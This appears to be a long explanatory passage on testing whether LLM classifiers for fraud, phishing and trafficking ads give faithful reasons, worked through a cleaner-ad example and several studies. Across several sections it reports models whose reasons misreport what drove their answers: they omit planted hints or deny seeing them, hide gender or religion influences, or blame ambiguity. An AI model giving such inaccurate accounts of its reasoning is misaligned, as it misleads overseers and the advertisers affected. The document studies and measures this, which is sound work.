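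Another test needs no data on how common a cue is. The reviewer gives the model the same ad twice, asking once for the best reason to label it RISKY and once for the best reason to label it SAFE, and compares the cues. For the cleaner ad, the model might write that housing "isolates the worker" in one answer and "shows a commitment to staff welfare" in the other. A useful measure is

reuse rate = cues cited for both labels ÷ all cues cited for either label.

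If one answer cites housing, cash and the first-name contact, and the other cites only housing and cash, the reuse rate is 2 ÷ 3, or about 67%.

Some cues are ambiguous, and a good reason may say so, so a high rate doesn't prove overreach. The model overreaches when it presents the same cue as strong evidence for opposite answers. Reviewers can find these cases by grading the claims in each answer on the scale above. It also helps to include a few ads with clear evidence, such as one that tells workers to hand over their passports. A model that explains this away as an ordinary administrative step can produce a justification for almost any answer.

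The test's obvious weakness is that a model told to argue for a label may argue harder than it would when choosing for itself. The results therefore show how flexibly the model can interpret a cue, but they don't show how often its normal reasons claim more than the cue supports. To measure that, reviewers need to examine the reasons it gives for labels it chose itself, including incorrect labels.

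### Reasons for flagging harmless pages

When a classifier flags a harmless record, the cues it cites did not justify the label, even if they sound convincing. Counting these cues shows which ones a model tends to overrate. In *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?*, Ji and Kim (2025) counted them for website phishing. They gave six models the address, code and a screenshot of 19,131 phishing pages and 243 legitimate ones, and asked for a verdict with an explanation.

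The explanations for the false alarms mostly cited the same few cues:

| Model | False alarms out of 243 | Cited a request for data | Cited a mismatch | Cited a suspicious address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 15 | 15 | 14 | 12 |
| Qwen | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Llama | 16 | 14 | 12 | 13 |
| Janus | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 96 | 66 | 41 | 14 |

Many phishing pages need to request data, for example through a form asking for a password, but every real login page does too, so the request should carry little weight on its own. A suspicious address ought to be better evidence, but the models sometimes lacked information about which addresses a company uses. Ji and Kim attribute many of the errors to this kind of limited knowledge about brands.

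Some of the mismatches may come from how Ji and Kim prepared the data. They shortened the pages' code by removing scripts, styling and other elements, which could make it inconsistent with the screenshot. A model that reported such a mismatch would have described its input correctly but given the user a false impression of the website.

Models also overstate weak evidence when they call a page harmless. Ji and Kim sampled up to 100 of each model's explanations for calling phishing pages harmless. GPT-4.1 cited signs of trustworthiness in 63 of its explanations, Gemini in 76 and Qwen in 96. Phishing pages are designed to display such signs, so a familiar logo or a professional layout is weak evidence that a page is safe.

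These counts have limits. Gemini sorted the explanations into categories, including its own, and several models made only a handful of false alarms. The counts also leave out the explanations for correct verdicts. If a model cites a request for data every time it flags a page, finding that cue in all its false alarms doesn't help to identify them. A fuller test would compare how often the model cites each cue in correct and false alarms:

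P(cue cited | correct alarm) ÷ P(cue cited | false alarm)

A ratio near 1 would mean that an analyst can't use the cue to tell good alarms from bad ones, however much the model emphasizes it.

A reader can also treat the model's verdict as a cue. GPT-4.1 flagged 93.9% of the phishing pages and 2.9% of the legitimate ones, a likelihood ratio of about 33. If 1 in 100 pages that a company's staff visit were phishing, a flagged page would have about a 25% chance of being phishing. The statement "This is a phishing page" would then be wrong about three times out of four, so a fair summary of the evidence would be "This page has several features that deserve a check."

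## Changing the record to see whether the reason keeps up

In the cleaner example, changing one detail at a time showed what caused the label. Researchers test written reasons with the same kind of experiment. If a change in the record flips the label, a faithful reason for the new label should mention that change. None of the experiments below used fraud or trafficking records, so they show what such tests can detect but not how often a fraud classifier would fail them.

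### Adding a word

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, inserted words into records and checked whether the model's new reasons mentioned them. In one example, a model read about a man in a black suit and had to decide whether a second sentence followed from the description, contradicted it or did neither. For "A tall person in a suit", it answered "neither". When the researchers changed "a suit" to "a blue suit", the model switched to "contradiction", presumably because of the colour, but the reason it gave was "A man is not a tall person", which doesn't mention colour.

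Suppose a researcher makes 100 versions of the cleaner ad, each with one added word, such as "Polish cleaner wanted" or "Cash paid promptly weekly". The label flips in 20 of them, and in 12 of those 20 the new reason doesn't mention the added word. The same results give three different failure rates:

- 12 of 20 flips, or 60%
- 12 of 100 edits, or 12%
- 1 of 1 ads, or 100%, because at least one edit to this ad exposed an omission

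The 60% is how often the reason omits a word that mattered. The 12% also depends on how easily the label flips, so a classifier that rarely changes its label can get a low failure rate even if its reasons are bad. The 100% depends on how many edits the researcher tries, since one failure is enough.

Atanasova and colleagues report rates per flip and per record. They tested four ways of training a small model, T5-base, to give answers and reasons. The table shows the set-up with the most failures on each task.

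| Task | Records where an added word flipped the answer | Share of those with the word missing from the reason | Share of all records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence logic | 67% | 55% | 37% |
| Common-sense questions | 67% | 88% | 59% |
| Picking the nonsensical sentence | 62% | 84% | 52% |

The last column is the product of the other two and contains the paper's most prominent figures. The researchers tried up to 32 insertions per record and note that trying more could raise these figures. One researcher also read 800 reasons to check whether any referred to the added word in different terms, and found none that did.

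An added word can also change the label indirectly. "Polish" might make a model give more weight to the housing, and a reason that cites the housing would then be partly right. Atanasova and colleagues expect such cases to be rare but did not test this. They argue that the reason should still mention the added word, because adding it changed the label.

### Reasons that mention everything

A model can pass the insertion test every time by copying the whole record into its reason, since the copy always contains the added word. But a moderator can't learn from it which details mattered. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) points out this loophole and proposes a correlational test to close it, which checks whether reasons mention influential words more often than unimportant ones.

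The researchers first measure the effect of each edit as the total change in the label probabilities, divided by two:

I = ½ Σ |P(label | edited record) − P(label | original record)|

With only two labels, the effect is how far the probability of RISKY moved, so a rise from 0.60 to 0.90 gives an effect of 0.30. The insertion test counts only label flips, so it includes a move from 0.49 to 0.51 but not one from 0.01 to 0.49.

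They then set M to 1 if the new reason mentions the added word and to 0 if it doesn't. The score is the correlation between I and M over all edits, where Ī and M̄ are the averages:

score = Σ(Iᵢ − Ī)(Mᵢ − M̄) ÷ √[Σ(Iᵢ − Ī)² × Σ(Mᵢ − M̄)²]

A score of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means that mentions carry no information about effects. A classifier that always copies the ad into its reason can't score above 0, because M never varies.

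For the cleaner ad, a simpler version of the score replaces I with 1 if the edit flipped the label and 0 if it didn't. The reasons mentioned the added word in 8 of the 20 flips, or 40%. If they also mentioned it in 8 of the 80 edits that didn't flip the label, or 10%, the correlation is 0.33. If they mentioned it in 32 of those 80, also 40%, the correlation is 0. The insertion test would give a failure rate of 60% in both cases.

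Siegel and colleagues applied both tests to three sizes of Llama 2, measured in billions of parameters (B). These are the results when the model gave its answer before its reason:

| Task | Insertion test failures, 70B | Correlation, 7B | Correlation, 13B | Correlation, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence logic | 29.3% | 0.245 | 0.227 | 0.411 |
| Common-sense questions | 24.1% | 0.047 | 0.055 | 0.083 |
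| Picking the nonsensical sentence | 70.0% | 0.040 | 0.036 | 0.172 |

The common-sense questions had the fewest insertion test failures but a correlation close to zero. The reasons for that task tended to be long and repeat much of the question, so they included the added word whether or not it mattered.

### Do larger models give more faithful reasons?

The largest Llama 2 model did best on all three tasks, but three sizes of one model are weak evidence for a trend. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, 2025) therefore ran the tests on 75 models from 13 families, with 20,000 edits per task. Within each family, larger models gave more faithful reasons, and models that did better on the tasks also tended to be more faithful.

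Large models still failed in individual cases. The researchers gave Qwen 2.5 72B a text about an older man sweeping the ground while someone else entered a building. The model assigned a 99.8% probability that the text neither proved nor ruled out that the man was outdoors. When the researchers described the building as "greyish", the model assigned a 93.8% probability that he was outdoors. Its reason cited the sweeping but not the building's colour.

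The trend with model size may not hold for fraud. On common-sense tasks, a capable model probably relies on the same considerations as a person, so a reason that sounds human is likely to be faithful. But when a fraud classifier relies on the name Marta, the most plausible reason leaves the name out. Siegel and colleagues warn that common-sense tasks could make models look too faithful if models tend to conceal influences that people would object to.

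They also found that the correlation depends on how often edits change the label. In the cleaner example, the reasons mentioned 40% of the words that flipped the label and 10% of the others, which gave a correlation of 0.33. For Qwen 2.5 72B on the nonsensical-sentence task, only 1.4% of edits changed the answer. At that flip rate, the same mention rates would give a correlation of 0.12. Two fraud classifiers tested on different ads could therefore get different scores for equally good reasons.

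Their alternative, F-AUROC, compares the two mention rates directly. It combines results from prompts that ask for shorter and longer reasons. Scores run from 0.5 (no information) to 1 (perfect). A single prompt with rates of 40% and 10% would score 0.65 at either flip rate.

### Letting the model change the record

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, had the model make the change itself. After labelling a text, it explained the label in one of three ways:

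- It rewrote the text to get a different label.
- It listed the words without which the label could not be determined, and a program blacked them out.
- It blacked out those words itself.

The researchers then gave the changed text to the same model in a new session, since in the old conversation it might have returned the requested label only because they had asked for it. A rewrite passed if the model now gave the requested label, and a blacked-out text passed if the model answered that it could no longer tell.

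The results varied by model and task. Rewrites by Llama 2 70B were faithful only on film reviews, while its word lists were faithful only on sentence logic and simple questions about stories. On film reviews, the most faithful method was rewriting for Llama 2, listing words for Mistral 7B and blacking out words for Falcon 40B. Madsen and colleagues conclude that people shouldn't trust such explanations in general, because a method that works for one model and task may fail for another.

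They used only texts that the models had labelled correctly. A fraud team would also need to test mislabelled texts, since a misleading reason can do the most harm to an honest advertiser when the label is a false alarm.

Suppose the model explains its RISKY label for the cleaner ad by blacking out the word "cash". In a new session, it still labels the redacted ad RISKY, so the explanation fails. If it instead blacks out the line about housing, the label changes and the explanation passes, even though the name Marta also mattered. Passing therefore shows that removing the chosen words can change the label, but other words may also have mattered. Blacking out the entire ad would pass too, though Madsen and colleagues saw no model do this.

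Atanasova and colleagues tried the reverse, building a new record from the reason alone and checking whether the model gave the same answer. On the sentence-logic task, they could rebuild only 39% to 45% of records. The answer changed for 17% to 24% of the rebuilt records, or 8% to 10% of all records. Their method relied on sentence patterns that reasons in that dataset tend to follow, so it wouldn't transfer easily to fraud classifiers.

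### Changing one concept at a time

Reasons for fraud labels usually refer to broad concepts, such as housing, pay or the identity of the contact, and one concept may involve several words. *Walk the Talk?*, by Katie Matton and colleagues, tests these concepts in four steps:

1. A helper model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in a question and some plausible alternatives for each.
2. The helper rewrites the question with one concept removed or replaced and everything else unchanged.
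3. The model under test answers each version 50 times and gives its reasons.
4. The helper records which concepts each reason presents as having influenced the answer.

The size of a concept's effect is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the answer probabilities moved:

effect = Σ P(answer | edited) × ln[P(answer | edited) ÷ P(answer | original)]

If a concept has several alternative values, its effect is the average over them. The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between the effects of its concepts and how often the reasons cite them.

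The cleaner ad shows how this works, with invented figures that are less clear-cut than before:

| Concept | RISKY, original ad | RISKY, edited ad | Effect | Reasons that cite it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 90% | 30% | 1.03 | 80% |
| Contact's name | 90% | 50% | 0.51 | 0% |
| Cash pay | 90% | 90% | 0 | 90% |

The correlation between how often the reasons cite a concept and the concept's effect is about −0.1, so citation frequency would not help anyone guess the effect. The reasons reflect housing accurately, but they omit the name and cite cash, which had no influence.

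A correlation based on three concepts is very unstable, so Matton and colleagues combined information across questions, assuming that concepts of the same kind have effects of similar size. They tested three models on 30 questions designed to bring out social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. The brackets give 90% credible intervals, the ranges that probably contain the true scores.

| Model | Social bias | Medicine |
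|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

GPT-3.5, the least advanced of the three, scored highest on both sets. This runs against the trend with size, but the intervals overlap so much that the ranking could easily be due to chance.

The results for single questions are more informative. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale, and asked which was generally incompetent. The low-income man was asking for help with measurements, and the rich man was checking the oven. GPT-4o almost always answered that it couldn't tell. Its reasons always cited what the men were doing, which had an effect of only 0.03 on its answers, and never their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64.

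When Matton and colleagues removed mention of the men's wealth, GPT-4o often chose the man asking for help. They suggest that safety training had made the model avoid judging people when their social identity is mentioned. That caution may be desirable, but the model's explanation attributed its answer to the ambiguity of the question.

GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on this question, although only 2% of its reasons mentioned wealth, which had an effect of 0.28. The score was high because its reasons always mentioned the men's actions, which had a larger effect. A fraud team that looked only at the average score could therefore miss the kind of omission it most needs to find.

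Similar omissions appeared in the reasons given for answers to medical questions. In one case about a young woman with signs of an eating disorder, her mental state on arrival influenced Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer more than any other concept, with an effect of 0.32, but the model never cited it in its reasons. It always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

### Hints that the reason leaves out

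Another way to test for omissions is to plant a hint in the prompt. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added text that suggested a particular answer. Models often moved towards that answer but didn't mention the text in their reasoning, according to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026). Later tests found cases where models trained to reason at length used a hint but denied having seen one.

Turpin and colleagues also used social cues, adding weak evidence to ambiguous questions about two people that a model could cite to justify a biased choice. Matton and colleagues give an example inspired by this work, in which GPT-3.5 chose between a man and a woman for a nursing job and preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When they swapped the candidates' genders and left everything else the same, it preferred the other candidate, now the woman, in 70%. GPT-3.5 cited age and skills in its reasons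 but never gender.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, repeated the hint test on three small models that wrote out their reasoning before answering. The hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured an answer, a line of metadata containing the answer, or black squares marking it. In every combination of model, task and hint, the reasoning did not mention the hint in at least 80% of the cases where the model switched to the suggested answer. With metadata and black squares, the figure was close to 100%. They cite Chen and colleagues (2025) for similar earlier findings.

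A fraud record can easily contain a hint, such as an old risk score in a data field or a colleague's note that the sender looks suspicious. If the classifier copies that judgement and then cites the greeting and the links as its reasons, an analyst may think two independent checks agree.

Zaman and Srivastava dispute the usual conclusion from these results. They argue that every written explanation has to compress a complicated computation, so reasoning that omits the hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. In many settings, replacing such reasoning with three dots changed the answer in over 20% of cases, so the text often affected the answer. They also found that a hint can influence the answer through the reasoning even when the reasoning doesn't mention it.

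They then generated many responses to each question to see whether any would mention the hint. With 16 attempts, Gemma 3 4B mentioned the professor at least once for nearly 90% of questions. The other two models stayed below 50%, and extra attempts made little difference for the metadata and black-square hints.

The 90% is only weakly reassuring, because it covers 16 attempts and a moderator normally sees one reason. If each attempt had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts would be about 89%, but about seven in eight of the reasons that moderators read would still omit it. Zaman and Srivastava are right that omitting one influence doesn't make the rest of a reason false, but a moderator who knows only that the reason is incomplete still doesn't know what is missing.

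### Searching for cues nobody thought to test

A researcher who plants a hint or swaps a gender must first guess what might influence the model. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated this guessing in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. They showed a language model 30 varied records from a task and asked which details might affect a decision. For each suggestion, the model wrote instructions for making two versions of a record, one that emphasised the detail and one that removed or reversed it. They then ran the versions through the classifier and checked whether its reasoning cited the detail.

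Small edits can tip borderline decisions in either direction, so the researchers looked for an imbalance. Suppose a team changes the contact's name in 1,000 ads, and 40 labels go from RISKY to SAFE while 10 go from SAFE to RISKY. The change lowers the share of RISKY labels by 3 percentage points. McNemar's test uses only the 50 labels that changed:

(40 − 10)² ÷ (40 + 10) = 18

If the name made no difference, an imbalance this large would occur only about twice in 100,000 tries. Arcuschin and colleagues also made the test stricter when they checked more details, because otherwise some would appear to matter by luck.

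They called a detail an unverbalized bias if it passed this test and the reasoning cited it in at most 30% of the decisions that changed. "Bias" here means any systematic influence, whether or not it is unfair. They tested seven models on three tasks:

| Task | Records | Examples of influences that reasons rarely cited |
|---|---|---|
| Inviting job applicants to interview | 1,336 | Gender, names associated with Black people, ability in Spanish |
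| Approving loans | 2,500 | Gender, ethnicity, religion, command of English, formal tone |
| Admitting students | 1,500 | Gender, ethnicity |

Most effects were between 2 and 6 percentage points. All the gender effects favoured women, and all the race or ethnicity effects favoured minorities. The researchers caution that the direction of these effects may partly reflect other features of the records. Command of English and formal tone are particularly relevant to fraud, where people often treat clumsy writing as a warning sign.

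In one loan case, Claude Sonnet 4 was given two applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, and its written reason was the applicant's debts relative to income. It approved the other, and the reason given was that good credit outweighed the same debts. Both reasons are grounded and plausible, so the problem is visible only when the two decisions are compared.

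To check their method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to favour or disfavour certain details and either hide the bias or state it in its reasoning. The method found 34 of the 40 hidden biases and correctly flagged none of the 40 stated ones. It is less reliable at finding small effects. A third of the biases it reported have 95% confidence intervals that include zero.

The low citation rates are also weaker evidence of omission than they seem, because many of the decisions that changed may have been borderline ones that any edit could have reversed. Changing the religion raised Claude's approval rate for minority applicants by 3.7 percentage points, and the reasoning cited religion in 12.4% of the decisions that changed. Working back from the published p-value, about 355 of the 2,500 decisions probably changed, roughly 224 in favour of the minority applicant and 131 against.

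If religion accounted for only the surplus of 93, perfectly faithful reasoning would cite it in about 26% of the changed decisions. That is below the 30% cut-off, so the search could flag a model that omits nothing. The observed 12.4% is below even that 26%, so some omission remains likely. Asking for several answers to each version, as Matton and colleagues did, would help separate real effects from instability.

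Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic details far more often than the other models. In loan decisions, it sometimes noted the applicant's background and called it irrelevant. The checker tended to count this as citing the detail, so the search can miss an influence that a model mentions but denies. If a trafficking classifier writes "the contact's name played no role" but changing the name changes the label, that should count as a failure.

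### Do unnatural records spoil the test?

Adding a word can produce a record that nobody would write, such as "Cash paid exultantly weekly." If the label then flips, the odd wording may be the cause, and the flip may be weak evidence of how the model classifies ordinary ads.

Atanasova and colleagues compared random insertions with insertions written by a trained model, which presumably fitted the text better. In 10 of 12 comparisons, the reason was more likely to omit a random word that flipped the answer than a model-written insertion that did so. Awkward insertions may therefore exaggerate how often reasons omit what changed the answer.

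Researchers have tried to filter out edits that are unnatural or change more than intended. In 2024, Siegel and colleagues had a language model judge how natural the insertions were and kept the top 20%. They found that many of these were still highly unnatural, so they kept only the top 5% in their 2025 study. Arcuschin and colleagues had a model check whether each pair of edits changed anything besides the intended detail, which removed 42% of the candidate details. Some odd combinations remained, such as a Hindu applicant named Miguel Garcia.

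Siegel and colleagues reply that a model's reasons still need to be faithful when a record is confusing, perhaps especially then. This is a good argument in fraud detection, where real ads and emails may be badly written or machine-translated, as the Teso Life ad seems to be. So even an awkward edit can prove that a classifier's written reasons leave out something that affected its decision. But estimating how often this happens on a real job board requires realistic edits, or pairs of real ads that differ in only one respect.

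Inserting words can also fail to reveal what the model relies on, however well they are chosen. If an ad already contains enough warning signs for a firm RISKY label, adding another will barely change the probability, even if the model would have relied on it in a different ad. A test set therefore needs borderline ads, and some edits should remove details instead of adding them.

### An edit set for trafficking ads

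The trafficking study gives some idea of which details to change. Zhou and colleagues' final classifier flagged about 45% of ads that asked for women, 31% of those that asked for couples and 3.5% of those that stated no preference. By location, the share of ads flagged ranged from 3% in California to 67% in Pennsylvania. The researchers did not analyse nationality.

These differences don't show what caused the labels. Ads for women may include many massage jobs, which the classifier flagged especially often. If so, industry could explain the entire gender difference. An edit can separate gender from industry by changing "female masseuse, age 30 to 40" to "massage therapist, age 30 to 40" and leaving the rest of the ad alone.

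For the cleaner ad, a small edit set could look like this:

| Detail | Edit | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | "Call Marta" becomes "Call Susan", or add "Polish speakers welcome" | A name also hints at age and class, so use several names |
| Gender | "Cleaner" becomes "Female cleaner" or "Male cleaner" | Test both, since adding any word may have an effect |
| Industry | "Cleaner" becomes "Masseuse" or "Office clerk" | Housing is unusual for a clerk, so also test ads without it |
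| Contact method | "Call Marta, 555-0142" becomes "Email Marta" | A company email address would also identify the employer |
| Location | Add "in Pennsylvania" or "in California" | The state may stand in for the job board |
| Nothing of substance | "Cash paid weekly" becomes "Cash paid every week" | Any change in the label is a sign of instability |

The last row provides a baseline. If harmless rewording changes 4% of labels and a new name changes 5%, the name may have no effect. A team should also test each detail in more than one way, because a model could react to one version but not another. In the hiring task, Arcuschin and colleagues signalled gender through pronouns, first names and explicit words.

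One ad is enough to try out the edits, but not to find a small effect. Arcuschin and colleagues used between 766 and 2,500 records per detail to detect shifts of a few percentage points. A team would need a similar number of ads for each row, preferably with several runs of each version.

The team would then compare each detail's effect with how often the reasons cite it. A classifier can reasonably take the industry into account if its reasons say so, since massage ads may carry a higher risk than clerical ones. An effect of nationality would be a problem even if every reason mentioned it, because honest employers would face extra scrutiny because of their contact's name. A moderator could at least object when a reason cites the name, and the team could use the cases where the reason omits it to improve the reasons.

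## Comparing the reason with measured influence

Most of the edits in the previous section test details that someone suspected in advance. Attribution scores every word in the record by how much it influenced the label. A reviewer can then check whether the words cited in the reason have the highest scores.

### Deleting one word at a time

The simplest way to calculate an attribution is to delete a word, run the classifier again and record how far the probability of the label falls. Suppose a model gives the ad for a cleaner a 0.90 probability of being RISKY. The probability is 0.30 without "housing", 0.50 without "Marta" and still 0.90 without "cash". The deletion scores are therefore 0.60 for "housing", 0.40 for "Marta" and 0 for "cash".

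Deletion scores can count the same effect twice. Here they add up to 1.00, more than the 0.90 the model started with, because housing and the name reinforce each other and both scores include their joint effect. Deletion can also miss an effect. If an ad offers "housing" and a "free room", and either phrase is enough for a RISKY label, deleting just one of them changes nothing, so both phrases score 0 even though the label depends on them.

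### Shapley values

A Shapley value deals with these problems by averaging a word's effect over many subsets of the other words. The method comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. To apply it to the cleaner ad, we need the probability of RISKY for every combination of the three words, with the rest of the ad unchanged. These figures are invented:

| Words left in the ad | Probability of RISKY |
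|---|---|
| None of the three | 10% |
| Housing | 50% |
| Marta | 30% |
| Cash | 28% |
| Housing and Marta | 90% |
| Housing and cash | 50% |
| Marta and cash | 30% |
| All three | 90% |

Now start with none of the three words and put them back one at a time. If cash goes in first, the probability rises from 10% to 28%. Adding Marta raises it to 30%, and adding housing raises it to 90%. The gains depend on the order, so the calculation covers all six orders and takes the average:

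| Order | Gain from housing | Gain from Marta | Gain from cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing, Marta, cash | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Housing, cash, Marta | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Marta, housing, cash | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Marta, cash, housing | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Cash, housing, Marta | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Cash, Marta, housing | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **0.47** | **0.27** | **0.06** |

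The three values add up to 0.80, which is exactly the difference between the full ad (0.90) and the ad without the three words (0.10). In general, for a record with n words,

φ(word) = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S plus the word) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every subset S of the other words, |S| is the number of words in S, and v is the probability of the label when only those words are present.

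Cash has a value of 0.06, although deleting it from the real ad has no effect. The value comes from hypothetical versions of the ad in which housing and Marta are both missing. The two methods can therefore disagree about a reason that cites cash. An analyst who wants to know whether the ad would still be labeled RISKY without the cash payment needs the deletion score.

Three words have only eight subsets, but the ten words of the cleaner ad have 1,024, and a long email has far too many to test. Programs therefore estimate Shapley values from a sample of subsets, usually with a method called SHAP. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) used SHAP to trace a phishing detector's mistakes, including one on a professional newsletter, to a simple but brittle rule of thumb the model had learned.

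### Scoring the words that a reason cites

Researchers often score the cited words as a group. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026), for example, uses two measures from an older benchmark called ERASER. Comprehensiveness is how far the label's probability falls when the cited words are removed, and sufficiency is how far it falls when only those words are kept:

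comprehensiveness = P(label | full record) − P(label | record without the cited words)

sufficiency = P(label | full record) − P(label | cited words only)

A faithful reason should have high comprehensiveness and a sufficiency close to zero. If we treat the three words as the whole record, the cleaner ad gives these scores:

| Words the reason cites | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
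| Housing and Marta | 0.62 | 0 |
| Housing and cash | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Cash | 0 | 0.62 |
| All three | 0.80 | 0 |

Comprehensiveness is nearly the same in the top two rows, because removing housing causes most of the drop in the classifier's score in both. Sufficiency shows that the reason citing housing and cash leaves something out. But a reason that cites everything gets the best result on both measures, so a fair test has to limit how many words a reason can cite or compare the cited words with an equal number of random ones.

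### Matching sentences to words

A program calculates these scores by deleting words from the record, so a person or another model must first split a free-text reason into claims and link each claim to the words in the record that it depends on. For example, the claim "The worker would live on the employer's premises" refers to "Housing provided" in the record but shares no words with it.

Some claims, such as one about an invented passport or "The ad names no company", can't be linked to any words in the ad. An evaluation should report how many claims it left out, or a reason with five claims could get a perfect score based on only one of them. Linking also discards what the claim says about the words. "The contact gives only a first name" and "The contact is called Marta" both link to "Marta" and would get the same score, although only the name itself affected the label.

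Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, automated the matching for free-text reasons written by DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. Patil trained linear classifiers, which give each word a fixed weight for each label, and used them to find the five words in a text that most supported a label and the five that most contradicted it. A program then checked which of these words appeared in DeepSeek-R1's reason, ignoring differences in capitalization, punctuation and word endings.

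| Texts | Supporting words mentioned: correct labels | Supporting words mentioned: wrong labels | Contradicting words mentioned: correct labels | Contradicting words mentioned: wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short descriptions of people, companies and so on | 52% | 30% | 12% | 21% |
| News stories | 53% | 47% | 15% | 25% |
| Film reviews | 28% | 21% | 13% | 20% |

DeepSeek's reasons included more of the supporting words and fewer of the contradicting ones when it was right than when it was wrong. The pattern held for two kinds of linear classifier and for lists of three, five or seven words. This difference might help a fraud team decide which labels to recheck.

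Patil's word-removal test is only indirect evidence of faithfulness, as Patil acknowledges, because the supporting words come from a linear classifier rather than from DeepSeek. On news stories, DeepSeek's accuracy was 84.8% when Patil removed the supporting words and 85.4% when Patil removed random words instead. So the words that mattered most to the linear classifier had little effect on DeepSeek's overall accuracy.

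The results for wrong labels may also have a simpler explanation. Patil describes ranking words by how they affect the linear classifier's own prediction. If DeepSeek chose a different label, even a faithful reason would cite words that count against the classifier's choice.

### Forced labour in news articles

Many studies avoid the matching problem by asking the model to copy out the words that mattered to its decision. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) did this with news articles about forced labour, which are closer to trafficking ads than most test data is.

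Brandl and Eberle used RaFoLa, a collection of 989 English articles in which two annotators looked for 11 indicators from the International Labour Organization and marked the words that supported each one. They chose the four most common indicators and tested four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters (Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral). They gave each model the definition of one indicator at a time and asked whether the article contained evidence of it. When a model correctly answered yes, they asked it to select the relevant words.

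The table shows the range of scores across the four models. Macro-F1 measures how well the models labelled the articles (1 is perfect), and kappa measures how closely their selections matched the annotators' (0 is the agreement expected by chance).

| Indicator | Macro-F1 | Agreement with annotators (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse of vulnerability | 0.25 to 0.57 | 0.12 to 0.17 |
| Abusive working and living conditions | 0.37 to 0.60 | 0.19 to 0.27 |
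| Excessive overtime | 0.60 to 0.79 | 0.21 to 0.48 |
| Physical and sexual violence | 0.65 to 0.76 | 0.27 to 0.41 |

Agreement was better for overtime and violence, which have obvious keywords such as "hours" and "sexual". It was poor for abuse of vulnerability, which an article may only imply. The annotators more often picked words that described people's experiences, while the models more often picked names, numbers and procedures.

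These scores measure plausibility. To test faithfulness, Brandl and Eberle masked the selected words a few at a time and recorded how far the model's preference for the correct answer fell. They did the same with the words selected by the annotators and by two attribution methods that use the model's internal computations. Gradient×input estimates how much a small change in a word's internal representation would affect the answer. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) traces the answer's score backwards through the model's layers.

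Masking the models' own selections produced the steepest fall when only 5% to 10% of the text was masked. At that stage, their selections were more faithful than those of either attribution method. Overall, they were at least as faithful as the annotators' selections.

The attribution methods often gave the most weight to formatting tokens, such as the marker for the start of the text. They also gave high weight to publishers' names, places and web addresses. A model may need a start marker to process any text, so a high score for the marker can be correct but irrelevant to forced labour. But a model could be using a publisher's name as a shortcut, much as it could use the wording of certain job boards in the trafficking data. An evaluator can exclude the markers, but should test the names' influence before dismissing them.

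### A study with the opposite result

Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, found that the words identified by attribution were more faithful than the words models selected when prompted. To measure faithfulness, they masked each set of words all at once and counted how often the label changed. The tasks were judging the logical relation between sentences, checking claims against evidence, and identifying medical professions from short biographies.

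At first, this test barely worked on the logic and claim-checking tasks. Masking every word changed fewer than 2% of the labels from Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B, because the models gave nearly every text the same label. No selection of words could look faithful under those conditions. Fayyaz and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the models, meaning they trained them further on examples of each task, and repeated the test. These are the results for sentence logic:

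| Model | Labels changed: model's own selection | Gradient×input | Random words | Words people marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 16% | 41% | 27% | 50% |
| Llama 2 7B | 33% | 46% | 27% | 50% |
| Llama 3 8B | 22% | 46% | 28% | 51% |

On one task, two of the three models picked words that had less influence than randomly chosen ones. The gaps were smaller on the other tasks, but gradient×input picked more influential words than the models did in all nine combinations of model and task.

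Several differences between the studies could explain why they disagree, the most important probably being the order of masking. Brandl and Eberle tested the models' selected words to find the most influential and masked those first, but they masked the attribution methods' words in the order each method ranked them. When they masked the models' words in random order, the early fall was much less pronounced. They ordered the annotators' words by the same testing, so comparing the models' words with the annotators' is fairer than comparing them with the attribution methods'.

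Another difference is that Brandl and Eberle used only correct labels, while Fayyaz and colleagues included wrong ones, where a model may have more trouble identifying what misled it. Attribution may also have been easier in Fayyaz and colleagues' study, which masked only words from the text itself. In Brandl and Eberle's study, formatting tokens could receive the highest attribution scores.

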